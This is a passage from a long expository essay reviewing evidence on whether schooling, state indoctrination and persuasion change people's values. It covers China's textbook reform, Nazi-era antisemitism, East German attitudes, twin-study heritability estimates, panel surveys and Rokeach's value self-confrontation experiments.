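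Most of the changes were in students' beliefs about how the country works, such as whether officials take bribes, whether courts deserve trust and how democratic China is. A person can revise these beliefs without caring about anything new. Answers to the questions closest to values in this report's sense changed much less reliably. Students did not become significantly more attached to their Chinese identity. If anything, they became less willing to put the environment before economic growth, the opposite of what the government wanted. They were about 7 percentage points more likely to say that an authoritarian government is sometimes preferable to a democratic one, but this effect was not statistically reliable once the researchers adjusted for the number of questions they had asked.

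The evidence on behaviour is also mixed. Students taught from the new books were about 5 percentage points less likely to have bought shares, which fits their greater doubts about markets. They were no more likely to have worked with minority students, and the differences in joining the Communist Party or planning to vote were small enough to be due to chance. Undergraduates have few chances to act politically, and first-year students had arrived in Beijing after its last local election.

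Cantoni and colleagues therefore used the Asian Barometer, a survey of the general population. Among Chinese people with at least twelve years of schooling, those who trusted local officials more were less likely to have joined a protest or refused to pay a tax. If the same link held for the students, the new textbooks would make them 15 to 20 per cent less likely to do either. But people whom officials have treated well will trust them more and have less to protest about, so trust that comes from a textbook may not have the same effect.

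### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Whereas the Chinese reform replaced some textbooks, the Nazi government changed nearly everything a child heard about Jews, in schools, films, newspapers and the Hitler Youth. Racial ideology took up 45 of the 105 pages in the Hitler Youth's training handbook. In one arithmetic exercise, pupils used the number of Jews in Germany to calculate what percentage of the population were "aliens".

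Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for traces of this teaching half a century later. They analysed the answers of some 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities to the German General Social Survey, which included questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if they scored 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale on each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money.

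About 4 per cent of the whole sample met this definition. In *Taught to hate* (2015), a short account of the research, Voigtländer and Voth put the share at close to 10 per cent for people born in the 1930s and around 3 per cent for those born after 1950.

Ten of every hundred Germans born in the 1930s were committed antisemites. If three of them would have been antisemites anyway, as in the later cohorts, the Nazi years account for the other seven. That is probably an overestimate, because older Germans are more antisemitic in general. A comparison of the 1930s cohort only with other people born before 1950, adjusted for factors such as education, found a gap of about 4 percentage points. The lasting effect was therefore perhaps four to seven people in a hundred, if the rest of the reasoning holds.

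Nazi teaching probably convinced more than four to seven in a hundred at the time. The survey took place after fifty or sixty years in which open antisemitism had been taboo, and many of the children who had believed what they heard must have stopped believing it. Others may have kept their views and hidden them from the interviewer (preference falsification). Milder prejudice was also more widespread. Averaged over all seven questions about Jews, people born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than everyone else, whose mean was 3.15 on the scale of 1 to 7.

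The gap also doesn't prove that schools caused it. Every German child of the right age was exposed to the Nazi programme, so there is no comparison group like Sichuan. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, flight, hunger and occupation as children. Those born in 1939 were six when the war ended, and children joined the Hitler Youth only at ten, so about half of this cohort spent little or no time in it. Voigtländer and Voth answer that children acquire prejudices against outsiders before they start school. That is true, but they may then have learned those prejudices from their parents.

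Germans born in the 1920s spent more of their youth under the Nazis than any other generation, yet the share of committed antisemites was unusually high only among the women. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. They found that fewer men born in the 1920s survived into the sample in places with a record of antisemitic violence, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the survey understates how many young men the Nazis had won over.

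Regional differences give better evidence. Between 1890 and 1912, several parties whose main programme was hostility to Jews competed in German elections, winning more than 40 per cent of the vote in some districts and none in others. The gap between the 1930s cohort and other Germans was larger where these parties had been strong. The paper's estimates put the gap at about 4 percentage points where they had won no votes and about 8 where they had won a tenth of the vote.

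Voth and Voigtländer's earlier paper, *Hatred transformed* (2012), found no increase in antisemitism among the young in areas where the Social Democrats and Communists had been in control. Nazi teaching therefore seems to have worked mainly by strengthening an existing prejudice. This offers little encouragement to planners who hope to give people values unlike those of their parents.

The local number of radio subscribers, cinema seats or party members made no difference to the gap. Voigtländer and Voth infer by elimination that schools and youth organisations were mainly responsible. They could not test this directly for schools, which were Nazi everywhere, because there were no places without Nazi schooling to compare.

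Some of the effect also passed to people who had never been through a Nazi school. In towns with an unusually high share of extremists among those born in the 1930s, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more antisemitic than the old election results would predict. That would meet the strictest of the ordinary tests of durability, though a town's character could have influenced each generation separately. Such character can last for centuries. Voth and Voigtländer had earlier found that towns which attacked their Jews during the Black Death were still more antisemitic than others in the 1920s and 1930s.

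### West German opinion after 1945

Most Germans nevertheless moved away from Nazism, and polls recorded part of the change. The American military government began surveying its zone in 1945, and in a series of polls up to the end of 1946, an average of 47 per cent said that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. In August 1947, 55 per cent said so. Respondents had reason to fear the occupying army and were unlikely to exaggerate their sympathy for the Nazis, so the true figure may have been higher. But those who called it a good idea could have been thinking of full employment rather than race.

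In 1951 the Allensbach Institute asked West Germans when in the twentieth century Germany had been best off. Forty-two per cent chose the years from 1933 to the outbreak of war, and 2 per cent chose the present. By 1970, 81 per cent chose the present. Too few of the adults of 1951 had died by then to explain this shift, so most of it must have come from people changing their minds. Their values may not have changed, because West Germany had become rich, and someone who cared only about comfort and order would have changed his answer too.

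Each of the victors tried to change German minds in the zone it occupied. American officials tried and punished large numbers of people, including many minor offenders, and made citizens visit concentration camps and watch films about the murder of the Jews. British officials concentrated on the main culprits. According to Voth and Voigtländer, antisemitism is lowest today in the former British zone and high in the former American one, even after accounting for how people there voted before 1945. They suggest that Germans resented the American programme as unfair. In 1948 the Jewish adviser to the American military government thought that if the army left, "there would be pogroms on the following day".

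Four zones are too few for a firm conclusion. The American zone contained Bavaria and the British zone contained Hamburg and the Ruhr, and these places differed in religion, industry and much else besides their votes. Still, the more ambitious programme apparently had no better results than the modest one. The largest planned effort to turn Germans against Nazism does not seem to have been the main reason they turned against it.

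### What forty years of communism left in East Germany

While West Germans grew richer, East Germans lived under a communist government that taught socialism in its schools and owned most of the economy. The two populations shared a language and, until 1945, a state. After they reunited in 1990, researchers could ask both the same questions.

*Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used a large household survey to compare what East and West Germans wanted the state to do. The survey asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are sick, unemployed or old. East Germans were considerably more likely than West Germans to say the state. The difference was greatest in the older generations, whose East German members had spent longer under communism.

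East Germans were poorer, so they had more to gain from a generous state. But the difference remained after the economists controlled for such incentives, according to *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2005), an earlier version of the paper. They also found that the two populations' views were converging, and estimated that the difference would disappear in one to two generations. They estimated that most of the convergence came from individual East Germans changing their minds, and a smaller part from older people dying and younger people reaching adulthood.

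Twenty-seven years after reunification, the difference remained and was shrinking more and more slowly. It also appeared among people who had never lived under communism. Germans born in the 1990s with at least one parent from the East were more likely than others to hold the state responsible for the financial security of families and the elderly.

These surveys don't show what about East Germany had this effect. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions communist teaching in schools as one possibility. Another is that people got used to a state that provided them with work, a flat and a nursery place. If habit was the cause, people got their values from living under these policies, not from lessons about them. The Soviet refugees in the Harvard interviews similarly wanted to keep free medical care.

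The East German government failed to win its citizens' loyalty, which it had wanted most. In the free election of March 1990, the former ruling party won 16 per cent of the vote, and the alliance that promised the quickest reunification won 48 per cent. Citizens who wanted generous pensions from a West German government had not become the socialists that their teachers had tried to produce.

The economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann challenged the comparison between East and West Germany in 2020. They showed that the regions on either side of the later border already differed before the Second World War, when the future East had a larger working class, more women in paid work and lower church attendance. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two halves differently. About a fifth of the East's population also left for the West before the government built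 the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who left were not a random sample of the population.

Each of these points could produce a difference that looks like an effect of communism. A region of factory workers might have wanted a protective state even without communist rule. Selection is a problem here too, because if the people who most disliked state control fled, those who remained would favour it more on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

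The stronger result among older East Germans could mean that a longer time under communism had a greater effect, but it may also reflect the pre-war differences, since older people grew up closer to them in time. The convergence after 1990 is better evidence for Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's argument, because it shows that such views respond to the system people live under. Communism therefore probably increased the demand for state provision, but by less than the raw comparison suggests.

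### Atheism in Russia and in East Germany

Communist governments also tried to end religion, with very different results. The Soviet authorities closed or demolished most churches and mosques, shot or imprisoned thousands of clergy, taught "scientific atheism" in schools and universities, and invented secular ceremonies for births and weddings. The sociologist Paul Froese, who has written about the campaign's failure, points out that most older Soviet citizens kept their religious beliefs and that many people born long after the revolution became religious.

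After the state stopped promoting atheism, the share of Russians who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31 per cent in 1991 to 72 per cent in 2008. But only about 7 per cent went to church at least once a month that year. For many people, "Orthodox" seems to mean little more than "Russian". The state's campaign failed to make people atheists, but it may have destroyed the habit of worship, which families pass on by practising it.

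East Germans left the church under communist rule and did not go back when it became safe. Church membership fell from more than nine in ten people in 1950 to about a third by 1989. In an international survey in 2008, 52 per cent of people in the former East Germany said they did not believe in God, compared with about 10 per cent in the former West and 7 per cent in Russia.

The East German authorities used less violence than the Soviet ones. Their best-known instrument was the *Jugendweihe*, a ceremony at about fourteen in which young people pledged themselves to socialism. Pupils who refused could be denied a university place. The Protestant churches at first declared the ceremony incompatible with confirmation, so families had to choose between them, and most chose the *Jugendweihe*. Many families in eastern Germany still hold one today, without the socialist pledge, because it is a pleasant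 occasion with relatives and presents.

Part of the explanation must lie in earlier history. Becker and colleagues show that church attendance was already lower in the future East before the war, and industrial Saxony had a movement of working-class freethinkers from the nineteenth century. In Russia, the Orthodox Church's ties to the nation's history made it attractive again when communism collapsed. Roman Catholicism had the same advantage in Poland, where communist rule barely weakened it. As with antisemitism under the Nazis, the teaching had its greatest lasting effect where many people were already moving in that direction.

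### Backlash and unintended lessons

In some cases the pupils moved the other way. After the First World War, several American states banned German from their schools to assimilate the children of German immigrants. The political scientist Vasiliki Fouka studied the bans in Ohio and Indiana, again using difference in differences. She compared people of German descent who were at school when the bans took effect with those in neighbouring states and those too old to be affected.

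As adults, the affected children were more likely to marry within the German community and to give their own children distinctly German names, and less likely to volunteer for the American army in the Second World War. These choices, which sometimes involved great personal sacrifice, are better evidence of what people value than answers to a questionnaire. One likely explanation for these results is that parents who saw the school attacking their culture tried harder to teach it at home. Economists have turned this idea into a formal model.

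Schools in Catalonia began to teach in Catalan as well as Spanish in 1983. The economists Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella found that people with more years of this schooling felt more Catalan, including those whose parents came from elsewhere in Spain. Cantoni and colleagues object that the language and content of lessons changed together, at a time of wide political change, so it is hard to tell which was responsible. The contrast with Ohio is still suggestive, because Catalan schools added to what children had at home, while the American laws tried to take some of it away.

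A curriculum can also teach unintended lessons. The rulers of the United Arab Emirates wanted fewer citizens to depend on comfortable government jobs, so they reformed some schools to produce enterprising, patriotic and tolerant young people. *Bedouins into Bourgeois* (2017), by the American political scientist Calvert Jones, compares pupils in these schools with pupils in ordinary government schools. The reformed schools seem to have produced young people who were proud of their country but felt more entitled to a government job and were less interested in starting a business. Jones blames the constant praise of the nation and its youth, which led pupils to conclude that the state owed them something.

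The most violent attempt to break the inheritance of values was probably in China. The communists took the old elite's land in the 1950s, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 they closed schools and universities and persecuted people for their family background. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and four colleagues traced the old elite's descendants. The children were no richer or better educated than other people, but the grandchildren earned about 16 per cent more than their contemporaries and had spent more years at school.

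The grandchildren also minded inequality less, thought more highly of individual effort and the market, and were more convinced that hard work leads to success. Their families had lost their property and, for a time, their schooling, so they had little to hand down except what they could say and do at home. However, the grandchildren were also doing well when they were surveyed, and prosperous people often believe in hard work. Some of their views may have come from their own success after the 1978 reforms rather than from their grandparents.

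### Indoctrination across countries, and Russia's wartime lessons

These cases come from a few countries, and researchers have tended to study the dramatic ones. The V-Indoc dataset, which draws on ratings by 760 country experts, should eventually allow broader comparisons. Researchers can match these ratings to the years when survey respondents were at school, and compare people from the same country who grew up under stricter and looser regimes.

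Such comparisons will be weaker than the Chinese one. A government that tightens control of schools usually also tightens control of newspapers, courts and police, so pupils taught in those years differ from other pupils in more than their lessons. Knowing the outcome may also influence the experts' ratings. An expert who knows that a population stayed loyal to its dictator might well overrate how effectively the dictator's schools controlled people.

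A programme can be hard to evaluate even while it is running, as in Russia. Since September 2022, a few months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian schools have started the week with a lesson called "Conversations about Important Things", which covers patriotism, history and the government's view of the war. A new history textbook for the oldest pupils followed in 2023. The lessons began everywhere at the same time, so no region can serve as a comparison group. Researchers could compare pupils who left school just before the lessons started with slightly younger ones who took them, but the older group also reached military age sooner, which may affect their views of the war. And because Russian law punishes people for "discrediting" the army, survey answers may show only what respondents think is safe to say.

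## Twin studies and long-running surveys of the same people

The Chinese textbooks and the Nazi schools shifted the average views of an age group, but children who had the same lessons still grew up to disagree with one another. Researchers have used twins to estimate how much of such disagreement comes from inherited differences and how much from upbringing. Others have surveyed the same adults repeatedly to find out how often people change their outlook.

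### How the twin method works

Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

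It divides the variation between people into three parts that add up to 1. A is the share that goes with genetic differences, usually called heritability. C is the share due to surroundings that make twins alike, such as their parents or neighbourhood. E is everything else, including separate friends, accidents and errors of measurement. Let rMZ be the correlation between identical twins and rDZ the correlation between fraternal twins, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 a perfect match. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C, so

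rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A. The rest follows, in what geneticists call Falconer's formulas:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ.

Suppose twins fill in a questionnaire on conservatism, and their scores correlate at 0.6 for identical pairs and 0.4 for fraternal pairs. Then A (genetic differences) is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, C (shared environment) is (2 × 0.4) − 0.6 = 0.2, and E (unshared environment and measurement error) is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. So 40 per cent of the variation in this population is associated with genetic differences. This figure doesn't apply to any one person's conservatism, which can't be divided into genetic and environmental shares any more than a field's area can be divided into shares from its length and width.

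### Estimates for politics and morals

Actual results for political views are very close to this example. In 2014 the political scientist Peter Hatemi and colleagues combined nine studies of more than 12,000 pairs of twins from Australia, Hungary, Denmark, Sweden and the United States, according to ScienceNordic. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) gives the weighted averages as 0.40 for genes, 0.18 for shared surroundings and 0.42 for the rest. Hatemi's team also searched people's DNA for individual variants linked to ideology and found none that passed the usual statistical test. A great many variants probably each have a tiny effect, by influencing temperament. For example, some people may inherit a tendency to worry, which then affects their opinion on nuclear power.

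Genes may matter less to young people's political views. Schwabe and colleagues cite an American study in which identical twins were no more alike in conservatism than fraternal twins until after age 20. Perhaps teenagers go along with their family's views and follow their own inclinations once they leave home. But Kandler, Instinske and Bell expected to find the same pattern in 1,440 German families and didn't (*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, 2025). They measured authoritarianism (a preference for obedience, convention and collective security) and the wish for some groups to rank above others. Genetic influence on both was about as strong in twins aged 15 as in twins aged 21 or 27. Each questionnaire had only four items, so the researchers could have missed a modest change.

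Kandler and colleagues also explain why the simple formulas can underestimate heritability. People tend to marry someone with similar politics, so fraternal twins may get similar genes from both parents and share more than half of the genes that affect political views. If they shared 60 per cent in the example above, the gap of 0.2 between the two correlations would be only 40 per cent of A, making A 0.5 and C 0.1.

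The results for moral values are less consistent. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others hold that moral judgement rests on a few inborn concerns, or "moral foundations", such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested the theory on Australian twins and found these concerns neither heritable nor stable over time. Haidt replied on his website, The Righteous Mind, that their first questionnaire was so short and poor that it hardly measured the foundations. In *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2022) later ran two twin studies with 2,020 participants and found significant heritability. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* used moral dilemmas instead of Haidt's questionnaire and also found some genetic influence. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports that, in Australian twins, heritability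 was 58 per cent for equal concern for everyone's welfare and 42 per cent for willingness to harm some people to help more.

Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires, which had shown similar rankings of values across countries, produce lower heritability estimates. When Julie Aitken Schermer and colleagues gave one to twins in 2008, they found heritability between 11 and 38 per cent for nine of the ten values and no genetic effect on the tenth, achievement. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values. They noted that growing up in the same home often seems to do little to make twins' values alike, which may conflict with the usual theory that children take their values from their parents.

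These numbers can be used to check Orwell's comparison with cattle. Breeders predict how much a trait's average will change in the next generation by multiplying its heritability by the difference between the average of the animals they breed from and that of the whole herd. Suppose a dictator killed or expelled the fifth of the population with the strongest wish for liberty. The average among those who remained would be about 0.35 standard deviations lower. If that wish had a heritability of 0.4, their children would inherit a reduction of 0.14 standard deviations. By comparison, the new Chinese textbooks raised students' trust in officials by 0.25 standard deviations. A purge would also frighten the survivors and remove parents and teachers who might have passed on liberal ideas, and those effects would probably matter much more than the genetic one.

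### Are identical twins treated more alike?

The twin method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. Critics doubt this. Parents dress identical twins alike, teachers confuse them, and as adults they tend to stay in closer touch, which gives them more chances to copy each other's opinions. Falconer's formula doubles the gap between the correlations, so it also doubles any error in that gap. If more similar surroundings accounted for just 0.1 of the 0.6 correlation in the example, the heritability estimate would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

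Defenders of twin studies answer that people may treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike. They also cite three kinds of evidence. In a Minnesota study of twins who had grown up apart, the heritability of conservatism was 0.56, though few such pairs exist and many had met before being tested. Dalton Conley and colleagues (2013) studied twins whose families or researchers had been mistaken about whether they were identical or fraternal. The results largely supported the assumption that more similar treatment does not explain why identical twins are more alike, but they concerned traits such as weight and school grades, which are harder to copy from a twin than an opinion is. In 2010, Hatemi, Hibbing, Medland and colleagues added the twins' parents and other siblings to the comparison and corrected for measurement error, and the genetic share rose for most political attitudes.

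Critics have a newer argument, based on DNA studies. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* compares heritability estimated from measured genetic variants with estimates from twins. The DNA and twin estimates are 45 per cent and 70 to 80 per cent for height, and 6 and 58 per cent for behavioural problems. Some of the gap may come from genes that the DNA studies miss. But *We still do not understand family resemblance*, on the same blog, points out that identical twins are often more alike than the standard model predicts, either because genes work in combination or because the twins imitate each other. Imitation could therefore make the figure of 0.4 for ideology too high, while marriage between like-minded people could make it too low, though the true figure seems unlikely to be zero.

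### Why heritability sets no limit on a society

Height is one of the most heritable human traits, yet South Korean women born in 1996 grew about 20 centimetres taller on average than those born a century earlier. Better food made nearly everyone taller, but tall parents still had taller children than other parents did.

Values could shift in the same way. Suppose a government raised everybody's score for obedience by 20 points. Twins who had been 5 points apart would still be 5 points apart, so both correlations would stay the same, and so would heritability. Twin studies done before and after would give the same results despite the large change in the society.

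Heritability also depends on how people live. In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna argue that it should differ between societies and over time, because culture shapes the environment in which genes have their effects. If a state gave every child the same upbringing, heritability would be high, because most of the remaining differences between people would have to come from genes.

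Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether heritability matters for policy at all. Rietveld's *Heritability and public policy reconsidered, again* takes up this dispute. Arthur Goldberger's best-known example was poor eyesight, which glasses correct even if the cause is entirely genetic. His argument proves that a heritability figure can't show that values are hard to change, but it doesn't prove that they are easy to change. The twins in Hatemi's study lived in five modern democracies, and no twin study has compared a brother in a Tibetan monastery with one in the Hitler Youth.

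Heritability suggests that people given the same teaching will still differ from one another. A planner might shift pupils' average obedience a long way and still find some much less obedient than others.

### Do adults change their minds?

Older people tend to have different values from younger ones. In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2026) found that the oldest participants in their American and British samples scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than the youngest on concerns such as loyalty, authority and purity. People may come to care more about authority as they age, or these older people may have cared about it since their youth. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly over time.

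In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey used data from the American General Social Survey, which questioned three groups of adults three times each, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two accounts of why people change their survey answers. On the "active updating" account, a person has changed her mind and will keep the new view until something else changes it. On the "settled dispositions" account, she has a fixed tendency from earlier in life, and a news story or a bad mood has temporarily pushed her away from it.

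A third answer can separate the two. Suppose a woman agrees in 2008 that a working mother can be as close to her children as any other mother, and disagrees in 2010. If she has really changed her mind, her 2010 answer is the best guide to what she will say in 2012. If she has a settled view, her 2008 answer is just as good a guide. Kiley and Vaisey put this into an equation:

y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁].

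Here y₁ and y₂ are a person's first two answers, and y₃ is the value the equation predicts for the third. α is a constant, and β shows how well the earlier answers predict the last one. φ is the weight on the second answer relative to the first. It is 0.5 if everyone has a settled view and approaches 1 if people keep the changes they make.

For most of the 183 questions and scales, φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40 per cent showed no evidence of updating. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have repeated their new answer at the third interview by chance. The actual number was 147, about 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey therefore saw evidence of lasting change in less than 1 per cent of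 the sample. The figure was also below 1 per cent on most other questions, and never above 5 per cent.

These rates are probably somewhat too low. If 37 people had truly changed their minds and the other 220 had tossed a coin, 147 would also have kept the new answer, so a surplus of 18 could mean 37 real changes. That is still only 1.6 per cent. The model also has a limitation much like that of twin studies. If everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, the shift would change the constant α but not φ.

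Small changes can also add up. If a different 1 per cent of adults changed their minds for good every two years, a fifth of them would have done so after forty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) addresses this problem with six much longer panels, and its results are compatible with both a strong early imprint and continued change in adulthood. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* reviews 19 publications that followed adults with Schwartz's questionnaires, and examines the conditions under which values change. Researchers have reported shifts after people migrated or had children, and after the financial crisis of 2008. A government can bring about some of these conditions, but it would have trouble choosing which values people adopted as a result.

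### The impressionable years

According to the "impressionable years" hypothesis, people form their outlook in adolescence and early adulthood and mostly keep it afterwards. Kiley and Vaisey found partial support for this. The amount of lasting change differed by age on 22 questions, and young people changed more on most of them. For general political leaning and trust in other people, signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30. Most views on race, gender and civil liberties seemed to have settled before 18, the youngest age in the survey. But older people changed more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which young people may never have had to consider.

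The classic study of how political views change during the college years began in the 1930s at Bennington College in Vermont, where the psychologist Theodore Newcomb taught. Most of its students came from wealthy Republican families, while most of its teachers supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. In the presidential election of 1936, 62 per cent of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, but only about 15 per cent of third- and fourth-year students did. Newcomb followed up many of the women around 1960, and again with colleagues in 1984. Most had stayed well to the left of women with similar backgrounds.

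The Bennington College study is unusually good evidence that a change in early adulthood can last for life, but it doesn't show that the women's outlook lasted without support. Newcomb thought they had kept their views partly because they chose husbands and friends who shared them. The teachers had also wanted to acquaint sheltered young women with the world of the Depression, which is a broader aim than making them Democrats.

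In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and found clear differences in values between generations. Millennials, for instance, valued pleasure more than older people did. Because of such differences, a society's values can change as younger generations replace older ones, even if individual adults keep the same values.

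### How a society can change when its adults do not

In cohort replacement, older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Suppose a country's adults are aged 20 to 79, with equal numbers in each of six ten-year age groups. At the start, 20 per cent of every group approve of divorce. From then on, 80 per cent of people turning 20 approve, and nobody changes their mind after that age.

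| Years from the start | Age groups with the new view | National approval (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 6 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 of 6 | 30 |
| 20 | 2 of 6 | 40 |
| 30 | 3 of 6 | 50 |
| 40 | 4 of 6 | 60 |
| 50 | 5 of 6 | 70 |
| 60 | 6 of 6 | 80 |

Approval can rise by 60 points without anyone converting. Kiley and Vaisey think something like this explains most of the recent growth in American support for legalising marijuana.

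A planner can therefore change a society's values mainly through the young, and only slowly. In this example, a child who starts school at six counts as an adult fourteen years later. It then takes another thirty years for pupils of the new schools to make up half of the adult population. During that time, people with the old values run the ministries, bring up the children and, at first, do all the teaching.

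Even this assumes that the schools succeed. If they had a lasting effect on only four to seven people in a hundred, as in Germans born in the 1930s, the whole country would shift by only two to four percentage points in thirty years. The Nazis ruled for twelve years, long enough for younger people to replace a fifth of the adults in the example. The Soviet government had seventy-four years, long enough for all of them to be replaced, yet most Russians did not become atheists.

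### When adults change quickly

American opinion on same-sex marriage moved too fast for cohort replacement alone to explain, so many adults must have changed their minds. Gallup found that 27 per cent of adults thought the law should recognise such marriages in 1996, and 71 per cent in 2023. In the imaginary country, 27 years would replace 45 per cent of the adults. Even if all the newcomers had approved and approval among the older people had stayed at 27 per cent, the total would have reached only 60 per cent. The Americans who died in those years were more opposed than average, which would add a few points, but young Americans were far from unanimous in their approval.

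Kiley and Vaisey saw the same thing in individuals. Answers to all six of their survey's questions about gay rights showed active updating. They had expected this because the issue was constantly in the news and political leaders were changing sides, including President Obama, who endorsed same-sex marriage in 2012. They did not test whether the leaders had caused the change. More gay people had also come out to their families and colleagues, so many Americans learned that someone they already knew and liked was gay.

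Some of these Americans may have changed their minds about the law without changing their values. Someone who had always admired faithful marriage, for example, could have come to believe that gay couples wanted it too. Campaigners had certainly planned to bring about this change, but the polls can't show how much of it they caused. Researchers have tested some of the campaigners' methods of persuasion in controlled experiments, though over much shorter periods.

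Not all of the change has lasted. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage among Republicans reached 55 per cent in 2022 and had fallen to 41 per cent by 2025. Three years is again too short for generational replacement to explain much of the fall, though some of it may reflect changes in who called themselves Republicans.

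## Controlled experiments that try to change values

Experimenters can isolate the effect of a treatment by choosing at random who receives it, whereas polls can't separate the effect of a campaign from everything else that happened in the same years. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of, so a large later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Psychologists began running such experiments on values in the 1960s.

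### Rokeach's rankings

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach thought that a person has thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and that the values govern the attitudes. From 1966 he worked at Michigan State University on a way to change values permanently. He tried to make people notice existing contradictions among their own values, hoping that dissatisfaction with themselves would lead them to change. Other psychologists instead confronted people with opposing opinions or got them to act against their principles.

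In Rokeach's best-known experiment, new students ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality, salvation and a comfortable life. They then saw the average ranking by earlier students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. Rokeach commented that students seemed much more interested in their own freedom than in other people's. He also showed them that supporters of civil rights ranked equality far higher than opponents did, and suggested that the opponents might care only about their own freedom. A control group only ranked the values.

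More than a year later, students in the experimental group ranked equality an average of two to three places higher than they had at first, while the control group's rankings had hardly changed. In the meantime the NAACP, a leading American civil rights organisation, had written to students in both groups, inviting them to join for a dollar. Roughly a quarter of the experimental group replied, compared with about a tenth of the control group. Nothing in the letter connected it with the experiment, so these replies are better evidence than the rankings, which students might have changed to please Rokeach.

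In *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (1974), his student David McLellan tested which parts of the procedure mattered. He randomly assigned 300 students to a control group or to one of four versions of the procedure, and tested them again after four weeks. The full version gave students their own rankings, their peers' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation. Each of the other three left out one of these. The procedure had no reliable effect on how students ranked equality or freedom when it left out either the peers' rankings or the interpretation. Hearing the experimenter's interpretation was therefore not enough to change the rankings. Nor did students simply copy their peers, since the average student ranked equality low. They may have wanted to resemble the kind of student who supported civil rights.

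Other results fit Rokeach's theory less well. In *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972), another Michigan State thesis, students ranked equality higher, but their attitudes to civil rights had not shifted accordingly six weeks later. A version of the message about labour unions had no effect. A later doctoral thesis, *Genetically Modified Foods, Personal Values, Perceptions of Morality*, used self-confrontation and found little overall change in people's values.

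The method had more success with dieters. In *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988) found that people who had lost weight successfully valued wisdom more than happiness, compared with people who had failed. They then told some of 87 overweight adults about this difference. Those adults lost more weight than others randomly assigned to a discussion group or to no treatment. But dieters already want to lose weight, so the method may have helped them act on an existing desire rather than given them a new one. Grube et al. (1994) reviewed this research in *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors* and concluded that self-confrontation could produce long-term change, but that nobody had established how it worked.

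### The Great American Values Test

In 1979 Rokeach used the method on television, working with the sociologist Sandra Ball-Rokeach and the psychologist Joel Grube. One February evening, all three commercial stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington state showed the same half-hour programme, *The Great American Values Test*. The actor Ed Asner and the presenter Sandy Hill told viewers how Americans had ranked the 18 values in national surveys, then asked what it meant that Americans put freedom so far above equality. The programme also promoted "a world of beauty", which the researchers linked to protecting the environment. Stations in Yakima, a city in the same region, did not show it.

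Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube reported the results in a 1984 book that shared the programme's title. People who watched without interruption ranked the three values somewhat higher afterwards. Two to three months later, residents received letters asking for money for related causes, such as activities for black children and fighting pollution. Uninterrupted viewers gave several times as much as people who had missed the programme or been interrupted.

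This experiment was weaker than the one with the students because it compared only two places and people chose whether to watch. Viewers who watched the full half hour about equality may already have been more willing to give. The interrupted viewers are a partial check, because they had chosen the same programme but then had to deal with a telephone call or a crying child. But more interested viewers might have ignored the telephone, so the two groups may still have differed in how much the programme interested them.

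*Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* reports that equality declined more than any other value in national surveys over those years. Rokeach had found a way to raise it among students and viewers, but whatever lowered it nationally was affecting far more people.

### Later laboratory studies

Psychologists have since tried many other methods. Much of this work draws on a paper by Bardi and Goodwin, which defines value change as a change in how a person rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, and distinguishes temporary from long-term change. Under this definition, a student who rates kindness higher for ten minutes after a sad film has changed her values temporarily. In their model, a cue such as a song can make a value more prominent without conscious thought, but the effect fades unless the cue is repeated or the person thinks the matter through.

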